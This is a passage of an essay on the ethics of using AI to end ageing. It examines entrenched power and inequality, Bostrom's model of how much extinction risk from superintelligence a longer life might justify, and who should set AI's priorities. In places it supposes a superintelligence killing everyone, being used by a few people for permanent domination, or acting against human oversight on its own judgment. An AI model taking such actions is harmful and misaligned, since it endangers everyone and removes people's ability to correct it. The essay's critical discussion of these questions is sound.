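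Most of the extra papers came from outsiders, who had done little or no work on the topic before and drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Few of the stars had had any obvious means of blocking them. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on panels that judge grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Fewer outsiders moved in where the star's former collaborators still controlled funding or formed a close-knit group, though some of these differences could have been due to chance.

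The study partly supports Planck, but it is not good evidence that science needs people to die. The outsiders did not publish more in total, because they wrote fewer papers on other topics. Many were established scientists, so the fields gained newcomers without necessarily gaining young people. Each death also prevented any discoveries the star would have gone on to make. Azoulay and colleagues say the effect on society is ambiguous and draw no conclusions for policy.

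Most of the effect came from star scientists who died relatively young, while the deaths of older stars made little difference. This should still worry people who hope to end ageing, because it may mean that scientists lose influence over their field as they age and slow down. If so, ageing already makes some room for outsiders, and a star who stayed as vigorous as she was at 50 could discourage them for centuries.

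### Rulers and fortunes that do not age

Dictators can do more harm than dominant scientists who delay good ideas, because dictators can imprison the people who have them. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975 at 82, and Spain held free elections less than two years later. If he had not aged, he might still be in power. But a dictator's death does not always free a country. When Kim Il-sung of North Korea died in 1994, his son took over, and his grandson followed. In "When Dictators Die" (2016), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office since 1946 and found that their regimes usually survived them.

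Rulers can also lose power in other ways. A dictator who never ages but has a 5% chance of being overthrown each year will last another 20 years on average, while one with a 0.5% chance will last 200. Ending ageing would therefore help the most secure tyrants most, and AI surveillance of their citizens could make them even more secure. A dictator with centuries to lose might also protect himself more ruthlessly.

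Wealth could build up in a similar way. A million dollars that earned 3% a year above inflation would grow to about $7 billion in 300 years. Returns might fall if everybody saved for that long, and most people would spend some of the money. But an owner who did not die would never divide the fortune among heirs or leave an estate for the government to tax. Universities, companies and family trusts can already hold money for centuries, so part of this problem exists today. Long-lived owners would add their personal ambitions and long experience in avoiding taxes.

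In *Youth Is a Strategic Resource. Can Medical Science Slow Aging?*, Constantin (2019) expects slower ageing to add to existing tensions between generations. Today, a young couple who cannot afford a house can expect older owners to leave theirs eventually. If those owners stayed healthy for another thousand years, the couple would have good reason to be angry, even if they were glad that their own parents were alive.

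### Who would get the treatment first?

Jonas asked who should be eligible for a longer life: people of special merit, the socially eminent, those who could pay, or everybody. He thought only the last would be just. More expects the first effective treatments to be expensive and to reach rich countries first. That has happened with many medicines, and prices often fall later. But a delay of 30 years matters more here than it did for mobile phones, because many people will die before they can get a treatment for ageing.

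The unfairness would go beyond lifespan, because people who got the treatment early could spend the extra decades gaining money and influence, and use both to shape the rules for everyone else. Letting each person choose is a poor compromise if only some can afford the treatment, because a cleaner who dies at 75 because she couldn't pay for it did not choose to go without.

Still, banning the treatment until everyone could have it would not lengthen the cleaner's life. The philosopher John K. Davis made this objection in his 2004 paper "Collective Suttee", named after the custom of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre. He thought that people who would die anyway gain too little from others' deaths to justify denying those others a longer life. This is convincing if the rich merely live longer, but less so if they use the time to take over the government. The better response to unequal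 access would usually be to pay for the cleaner's treatment, and AI might make that easier by lowering the cost of developing and producing it.

### Rules that make room without anyone dying

A similar reply applies to the other harms. Countries can limit how long presidents and judges serve, universities can make professors give up their chairs after 40 years, and governments can tax large fortunes every few decades instead of waiting for the owners to die. More calls dying "not a responsible or healthy way to solve anything", and asks whether a doctor would refuse to cure a child of pneumonia because the child might later step on people's toes. He adds that if we wanted to limit lifespans for the good of society, we could start by executing everyone at 70.

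More is right that death is a crude remedy for entrenched power. It removes dictators, but it also removes people who hold no power, such as a retired bus driver. Rules can be aimed at the few people whose long tenure does harm, and they leave those people free to do something else. A judge who had to step down after 18 years could become a gardener.

The reply is weakest where people have enough power to change the rules. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the president's two-term limit, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay on. Ageing is the one limit on a dictator's rule that he can't yet remove. Less powerful people can get rid of limits too. In 1994 American universities had to stop forcing professors to retire at 70, and the economists Orley Ashenfelter and David Card (2002) found that retirements at 70 and 71 then dropped sharply. The rule discriminated by age, which was a good reason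 to end it, but a 400-year-old professor could make the same objection to being forced to retire.

Rules about jobs also don't limit informal influence. Almost none of the stars that Azoulay and colleagues studied held positions from which a term limit could have removed them. They discouraged outsiders through their eminence, which no law can reduce. Setting aside government research money for newcomers to a field might help, but the committee members who awarded it would still know the star's reputation. Forcing people to change careers would also have a drawback for the young, because a 25-year-old applying for her first laboratory job might have to compete with a former judge who already had 90 years of experience as a chemist.

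Democracy might not protect the young either. In a stable population with an average lifespan of 1,400 years, fewer than 4% of people would be under 50. They could never outvote their elders, and would depend on them for every rule that made room for the young. Jonas saw a similar problem for future generations, writing that "the non-existent has no lobby". Any country that wanted term limits and taxes of this kind would do well to adopt them before the treatment arrived, while most of its voters still expected to grow old and had children who would need the room.

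## Does the daily toll of death justify taking more risk with AI?

About 170,000 people die every day. *Superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might be able to end ageing. If so, each year spent making it safer or preparing for a world without ageing would also be a year in which some 62 million people died. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how large a risk of extinction could be worth running for the chance of a much longer life. The risks he finds acceptable are very high, and they depend heavily on how much a life without ageing would be worth.

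### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone. Other critics compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom finds that comparison misleading, since anyone who refuses to play Russian roulette walks away healthy, whereas everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has a small chance of dying each day without an operation, a risk that accumulates over time. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many years. She may be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

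The surgery analogy fits one patient better than humanity, because a patient who dies may leave children behind, while extinction would leave no later generations. Bostrom sets this difference aside by taking a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because eight billion people would die early, and the loss of later generations doesn't matter.

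### How a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence ended ageing, they would have about 1,400, because their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, their remaining life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

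The benefit matters a great deal. If superintelligence left ageing alone and raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33% (1 − 40/60). Bostrom also gives a general formula, in which launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the values of a year of life before and after. If life became both longer and twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

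The formula compares a good outcome with death, but one reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that superintelligence could also make life worse than death. A few powerful people might control it and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. If that were likely enough, the average value of life after a launch could be negative, and no risk would be worth taking.

### What if a longer life is worth less?

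Kass and Scheffler thought that people value their time partly because it is limited. If they are right, and each year of life without ageing would be worth only a tenth of a present year, the threshold would still be about 71% (1 − 10 × 40/1,400). It would reach zero only if a year without ageing were worth no more than one thirty-fifth of a present year, and hardly anyone thinks a healthy 140-year-old woman's life would be worth so little. Boredom also makes little difference. If everyone became like Elina Makropulos after another 300 years and got nothing from living longer, the threshold would be about 85%.

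These thresholds are so high because Bostrom adds up years of life. Someone who thinks mortality gives life its value should reject this addition, since lowering the value of each year changes the thresholds so little. A 20-hour film is not ten times as good as a two-hour one, even if no scene is dull, because a film's value depends on how its scenes fit together. Similarly, if Kass is right that extra years would leave people just as incomplete, a life of 1,400 years might be no better than a life of 80, and it would be foolish to risk the shorter life for the longer one.

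Bostrom considers a simpler view of this kind, called the *full cup*, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer adds little. Suppose a woman of 30 can now expect to live for 37 of the 40 years before she turns 70. At the risk of death that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, she could expect 39.4 of them. If only those years count, and they would be no better than they are now, she should accept at most a 6% risk of dying from the launch (1 − 37/39.4). This limit differs from the 97% in the earlier case only because the two cases value a long life differently; the assumptions about AI are the same.

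Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks people confuse being old with being ill, lonely and dependent. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that life does not lose its value at 70, but it doesn't show whether the 900th year would be worth as much as the 30th.

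He also allows for later years of life adding less value than earlier ones, noting that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip that might double the time they had left. His main adjustment makes the value of a lifespan proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. In the simple model, that would lower the threshold only from 97% to 93%. It also implies that somebody with 40 years left should accept a coin flip between dying today and living slightly more than another 102 years, which many people would surely refuse.

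### How long to wait for safer AI

People could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. Each year in Bostrom's next model, this research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage, while 2.5% of people die from ordinary causes.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of research lowers it by about five percentage points, which is well worth the wait. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year lowers it by only about two points. The loss from waiting that year is about as large, because the 2.5% of people who die during it miss an 81% chance of a very long life. The best time to launch is therefore after 9.4 years, when the risk reaches 19%. The table gives the best waits for other cases and the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

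| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% | Risk at launch if waiting was worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Further waiting soon becomes unnecessary if safety research is very fast, and is often pointless if it is very slow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a different model and finds that if safety research achieves nothing, a pause only exposes people to existing dangers for longer.

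Some of the results change a lot with the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's first timing model is zero. Discounting future years at 3% annually raises it to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait returns to zero, and with his adjustment for longer lives it becomes 4.4 years. Bostrom concludes that such changes do not overturn the general pattern. That is fair for many of his cases, but a government facing this one would learn little from the model.

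The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then by the same formula somebody with six years left on average does best if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 61%, and somebody with 60 years left does best if it comes at 13%. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

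He suggests that developers move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause before releasing it fully, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In his examples, researchers reduce the risk by 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the following year. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. But these rates are assumptions, and hurrying would be a mistake if researchers learned little from studying the finished system, or if competition kept developers from pausing.

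Bostrom worries about pauses too. A badly designed one could drive research into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban.

A treatment for ageing that did not require superintelligence would make it much less dangerous to wait for safer AI. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years at less risk to themselves than they would face by waiting ten years now. So if AI not much more powerful than today's can deliver the cures Amodei promises, the case for taking risks with superintelligence is weaker. Bostrom works out how such a treatment would change the best time to launch superintelligence, but he does not estimate how likely the treatment is.

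### A lottery with the same odds

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of people who die. One critic used this to construct an equivalent deal, in which a government draws lots, kills 97% of people alive today and gives the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years (3% of 1,400), which is better than the 40 people would otherwise have, but nearly everyone would call this an atrocity. The critic argued that a 97% risk of extinction is even worse, because the average is the same but the lottery would certainly leave 240 million people who could have children. At a 19% risk, the equivalent lottery would kill about 1.5 billion people.

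Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that the lottery would produce very unequal outcomes, and that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. The first reply is right, since he had calculated only life expectancy. The last is only partly convincing. A company that launched a system knowing it would probably kill everyone would be doing more than allowing technology to advance, although it would hope that nobody died.

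### Future people, and what people want for them

Bostrom himself argued for putting safety before speed in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarises his argument before disputing it. The argument is that faster progress might save billions of lives, but extinction would prevent all later lives, and there might be vastly more of those. Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could then justify a long delay. The person-affecting view doesn't count those later lives.

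A longer wait before launching advanced AI seems well worth it to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran the first timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that fell by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from 19% to about 6%.

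Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. If a medieval alchemist had offered a potion with a 5% chance of ending ageing and a 95% chance of killing everyone, the simple model would have favoured drinking it, and none of us would exist. Bostrom answered that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. He seems right, because a couple who spend most of their money on themselves may still be horrified at the thought that nobody will live after them.

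Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, complained that the calculation ignores much of what living people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom had argued that concern for family roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandson's sake, but he might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom told Kulveit that AI could explain the world better than anyone can now. He left the wish for the world to continue to a separate analysis of extinction, which he had postponed and might never write.

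That omission is serious because this wish does not cancel out the way family feeling might. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the two risks affect people's patience, notes that having children can partly make up for people's own mortality but not for extinction. A grandmother who dies at 85 may take comfort in knowing that her grandson will live on. If a failed AI launch killed them both, she would lose that comfort as well as her remaining years.

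### Häggström's criticism

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, had long admired Bostrom's work on extinction, but in *Full speed ahead!* he finds this paper reckless. He objects that it argues mostly for haste, while its disclaimers let Bostrom say he was only exploring one moral view. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave consideration of future generations for later.

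He also doubts the model's assumption about what people want. He expects that the average person would answer rudely if asked to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Some might be rude because they did not believe the offer. But many would probably refuse even if they believed it, because they care about more than their own lifespan or because they do not value a very long life in proportion to its length.

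Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He told his critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or endorse it all things considered, and that he sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but readers could easily take sentences such as the one calling surgery "the appropriate analogy" as his overall verdict. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

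Häggström's last complaint is that the paper does not mention consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and some people would refuse to take this risk with AI. Bostrom told Kulveit that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but it leaves open whether people who would accept the risk may impose it on everyone else.

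## Who should decide which problems AI takes on?

No company could ask eight billion people for consent before launching a superintelligence. Less dangerous uses of AI also affect people who never agreed to them. Researchers who spend their computing budget on ageing cannot spend it on malaria, and if a treatment kept nearly everyone in a country from growing old, life there would change even for those who refused it. So somebody has to set priorities for other people, and it seems sensible to begin by finding out what those people want.

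### What people say they want

Most people say they want long and happy lives, but not endless or perfectly happy ones. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, in *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), asked more than 8,000 people in 27 countries and territories how much happiness, health, freedom and other good things they would choose if they could have any level. On scales from 0 to 100, their answers mostly averaged between 70 and 80. In the first of two surveys, of 2,392 people in nine places, more than a third chose complete health, but fewer than one in ten chose "only happiness, no sadness ever". The median person wanted to live to 90 if they aged normally. With a pill for eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, though 29% wanted to live forever.

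People had more modest wishes in places with a strong Buddhist, Confucian or Hindu tradition, such as Japan and India. With the youth pill, the median lifespan they wanted was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere.

Few people, then, say they want the life without sadness that Pearce proposes. But most people also chose less than complete health, and they probably didn't want to be slightly ill. Some may avoid the top of a scale, which would lower the figure for happiness too. Hornsey and colleagues reply that this habit cannot explain the cultural differences, which also appeared when people wrote down a number of years rather than using a scale.

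Americans have been wary of much longer lives. In Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), 56% of 2,012 adults said they would refuse treatments that let them live to at least 120, although 68% thought most other people would accept. More expected such long lives to be bad for society (51%) than good (41%). Yet 79% said everyone who wanted the treatment should be able to get it, which means many people who would refuse it didn't want to deny it to others.

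More recent polls have found similar results. *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that 29% of Americans would like to reach 100. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) describes a poll of 1,000 American adults in which 61% would stop their bodies from ageing at a particular age if they could. Only 9% saw ageing as a medical condition that science should try to treat, so many people evidently want to escape it without thinking of it as a disease. *Увеличение продолжительности жизни* (ФОМ, 2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 1,500 people in Russia. Asked what humanity would gain if people lived to 120 or 150 on average, 68% saw no benefit or gave no answer.

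Curing disease is much more popular. In the large survey Teslo cites on fears about AI, Anthropic (2026) also asked Americans to choose their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's came first, with 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities, with 36%. Therapy and reducing loneliness were at the bottom. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these answers, but the polling company YouGov carried out the survey, and the result is not very surprising.

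### Why answers about very long lives are weak evidence

Small changes to a question about lifespan can greatly change the answers. For *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), Donner, Fortney and colleagues asked 1,000 people how long they wanted to live. When promised a youthful mind or a youthful body but not both, 65% chose 85 years. When promised both, 80% chose 120 years or more, and 42% chose to live indefinitely. The only options were 85, 120, 150 and no limit, so anyone who hoped to reach 100 had to choose an answer that was too low or too high. In a second survey, of 1,500 people, promising good health had a smaller effect, raising the share who chose at least 120 from 57% to 74%.

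Even when people are promised good health, surveys get inconsistent answers about how long they want to live. In 2018 YouGov found that 17% of Britons would want to live forever if ageing stopped and they were sure of good health. In YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?*, where people could imagine keeping their body at whatever age they liked best, 41% said yes. Futurism reports that when researchers offered about 900 Americans a hypothetical pill to live forever at their current age, a quarter weren't sure. Answers also varied between the surveys by Hornsey and colleagues. When people were offered eternal youth, the median age they wanted to reach rose from 150 in the first survey to 500 in the second in Peru, but fell from about 200 to 120 in China.

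People have had little reason to form a settled view on radical life extension. In Pew's 2013 survey, 54% of respondents had never heard of it. Those who had were evenly divided about whether it would be good for society, while those who had not were mostly against it. *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* found a much wider gap between committed supporters, who rated how ethical life extension was at 99 on average, and students, who rated it at 40. The supporters may have been won over by thinking about the subject, or they may have taken an interest because they already liked the idea.

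Survey answers about cancer deserve more trust than answers about living to 300, because many people have had cancer or watched a relative die of it. The surveys are therefore a fairly good reason to put disease first, but we can't learn from them whether people would be glad to be 300.

### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished they were. For example, if a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, a friend who knows the diamond is in box B would give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do something similar for everyone where people's better-informed wishes agreed, and mostly not to intervene where they still conflicted.

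This proposal would not make the moral opinions of one period permanent. If people in 1700 had built an AI to follow their values at the time, it might have protected slavery, but what they would have wanted after much more thought might have been better. The proposal could also account for things no survey can discover, such as how people would feel about their third century of life.

But the man can open box B and see the diamond, while nobody could check whether an AI had worked out humanity's wishes correctly. If it told a widow that a wiser version of her would not want to grieve, she would have only its word for it. There may not be a single right answer. A woman who read the Buddha for ten years and then Nietzsche might end up with different values from one who read them in the opposite order, and it is unclear which woman reflected properly. Somebody would have to choose the method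 of reflection before the AI began, and that choice could decide whether Pearce or Pope Leo won the argument.

An AI that used the idea only to make suggestions would be much safer. It could tell the widow what it expected her to want in a year, and why, and she could disagree.

### What the companies have written

AI companies already write principles for their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them" and to act in ways that people with very different outlooks could accept. It does not define good values as "a fixed set" of correct ones. Anthropic also hopes that humans and AI will work together to end ancient diseases. But it instructs Claude not to undermine human oversight,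 even when Claude is confident that doing so would be right, so a model that followed the constitution would not abolish grief on its own initiative.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, was more explicit about this in its 2025 versions. Models were to consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting instructions, but not to pursue that aim directly unless someone told them to. They were also to respect users' decisions and present different views fairly on contested questions. The document also said that "humanity should be in control of how AI is used", though OpenAI decided what the document said.

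Anyone can read and criticise written principles, and a company can correct them within weeks, whereas a law may take years. Askell and Carlsmith expect parts of their document to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". That is a good attitude, but the millions of users affected by their decisions have no vote on the corrections. Pope Leo's encyclical warns against letting a few people set the morality of AI for everyone else, and many Americans seem to share the worry. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

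These documents also give more guidance on how a model should behave than on which problems it should work on. If a drug company pays for a million hours of AI research on baldness, a polite and honest model will do that research. Sleeping sickness mostly affects poor people in rural Africa, who cannot afford that much research, and better principles for models would not change this. Public money could pay for the research instead.

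### Laws and public discussion

Governments can spend that money, and voters can remove a government that spends it badly. In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make the decisions. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%. One way to combine these preferences is for elected politicians to set the limits and experts to apply them.

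Britain did this with mitochondrial donation, a treatment that uses healthy mitochondria from a second woman's egg so that a mother does not pass on a serious disease. Mitochondria produce a cell's energy and have their own DNA, so a girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to her children. After scientific reviews and a public consultation, the House of Commons approved the treatment in 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and a regulator considers each application. Opponents had a chance to make their case, and Parliament could still reverse the decision for future patients. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births there. Ten years is a long time for a couple who want a healthy child, though much of the delay was medical rather than political.

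Members of the public can also help write an AI's principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Researchers then trained a model on the result. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. The experiment showed that public participation is feasible, but Anthropic remained free to ignore the public's principles.

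Discussion is more useful than a quick vote when a question is difficult. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey in which 198 Britons compared imaginary populations. Sixty-nine percent preferred a world of two million people who lived for 100 years to one of 64 million who lived for 75, although the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life in total. Some people may have considered this and still preferred the smaller population, but others may have just imagined a less crowded world. People began to prefer larger populations to still longer lives only when lives reached about 150 years. In *collective reflective equilibrium*, researchers treat such answers as evidence to weigh against ethical arguments, and revise whichever seems less convincing.

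The main danger is that a majority will decide something it should leave to individuals. If most of a country thinks lives of 120 years would be bad for society, it could vote to ban a treatment that would harm nobody else for decades. National laws also have limited reach. Malawi's parliament cannot tell a company in California what to work on, however much the work matters to Malawians, and children not yet born cannot vote anywhere.

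### Keeping many futures open

The philosopher William MacAskill would rather not choose a final goal for society yet. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that it would be unwise to have a superintelligence build a perfect society, because people have often designed such societies and later generations have found them horrible. But he also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because AI will create many at once and people will need a way to prioritize them. He suggests aiming for *viatopia*, a halfway stage from which society would be well placed to reach something close to the best possible future. Just as a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still get a good education, a society that doesn't know what it ultimately wants can still become richer, reduce the risk of catastrophe, learn to avoid war and give people time to reflect.

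Pearce and Pope Leo could both accept much of this, since neither would have to give up his own idea of a good life. Curing disease fits well too, because health is useful whatever else a person wants. MacAskill calls such things *primary goods*, an idea he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls.

Viatopia is less helpful when keeping options open has a downside. MacAskill asks whether we should speed up AI to cure disease or slow down to become wiser and safer, but viatopia does not specify how many deaths a safer path would be worth. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) made a related criticism of his earlier work, that it treats the needs and views of people alive now as "a drop in the bucket" beside the distant future. That criticism is less fair to viatopia, which would give living people more say, but someone with six months to live would still die before humanity finished reflecting.

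MacAskill also wants the arrangement to be stable enough that it is hard to overturn. That would help protect people from a dictator, but it could also make a mistake hard to correct, so somebody would first have to decide that the institution was the right one. Charbel Raphael, in a comment on the proposal, points out that shared values usually emerge from history rather than design. He suggests starting with principles that any organisation building superintelligence could sign, such as spreading power widely and keeping changes reversible.

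### Starting with what people can undo

When people disagree about whether a change is good, a useful rule is to start with versions that can be undone, and to ask for more evidence and wider agreement before making a permanent one. That way, nobody has to prove in advance that Williams was right about boredom or that Pearce was wrong about grief.

Taken literally, the rule would be too strict, because a cancer cure cannot easily be reversed and almost nobody would object to that. People's ability to judge a change afterwards, and to act if they think it was a mistake, matters more. A patient who regrets an operation can say so and warn others. But a treatment that changes what people want may also remove their wish to reverse it.

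Suppose a widow takes a drug that makes her stop minding that her husband died. She could stop taking it tomorrow, but she no longer sees any reason to. Villagers whom an AI has persuaded to stop thinking of their river as sacred could likewise return to their old belief, but see no reason to. Someone who has recovered from depression doesn't want it back either, yet we don't conclude that her doctors manipulated her. The important differences are that she wanted to get better before the treatment began, and that her new view of life is usually more accurate than the old one.

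A drug could be designed to wear off. If the widow's drug lasted a month and she had to spend a week without it before renewing it, she could decide while she was grieving again. Researchers could also begin with a few volunteers, then ask them and their friends and families how the volunteers had changed. Neither safeguard would work for genes that parents chose before a child was born.

| Change | Could the person stop it? | Would they still be able to want to? | Who else would have to live with it? |
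|---|---|---|---|
| Cure for pancreatic cancer | Yes, during treatment | Yes | Hardly anyone |
| Weekly treatment for ageing | Yes | Yes | Everyone, if most people took it |
| Drug that ends grief for a month | Yes | Once it wears off | Family and other mourners |
| Genes chosen before birth for lifelong happiness | Perhaps not | Probably not | Their descendants |
| Persuasion that ends a dispute over values | Not easily | Probably not | Later generations |

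A treatment for ageing would be easier for one person to stop than for a country. A woman who disliked being 200 could stop her injections, but a government that withdrew them from everybody would in effect sentence its older voters to death.

Delay can do irreversible harm too, because patients who die during it can't be brought back. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If a treatment that could have saved half of them were delayed by a year, about five million people would die who could have lived. The rule therefore supports moving quickly on a cancer cure as well as being slow to change what people want, and it would be a mistake to hold up the cure until people agree about changing what they want.

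People who are ill now should have a large say in how much risk to take with their own treatment. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the US Food and Drug Administration because many patients would die before the usual trials finished, and the agency later widened access to experimental drugs. Those patients were mostly risking their own lives, whereas launching a superintelligence to find cures sooner would risk everyone's. A dying patient's consent would therefore not be enough to justify the launch, even if she would gladly accept the odds in Bostrom's model.
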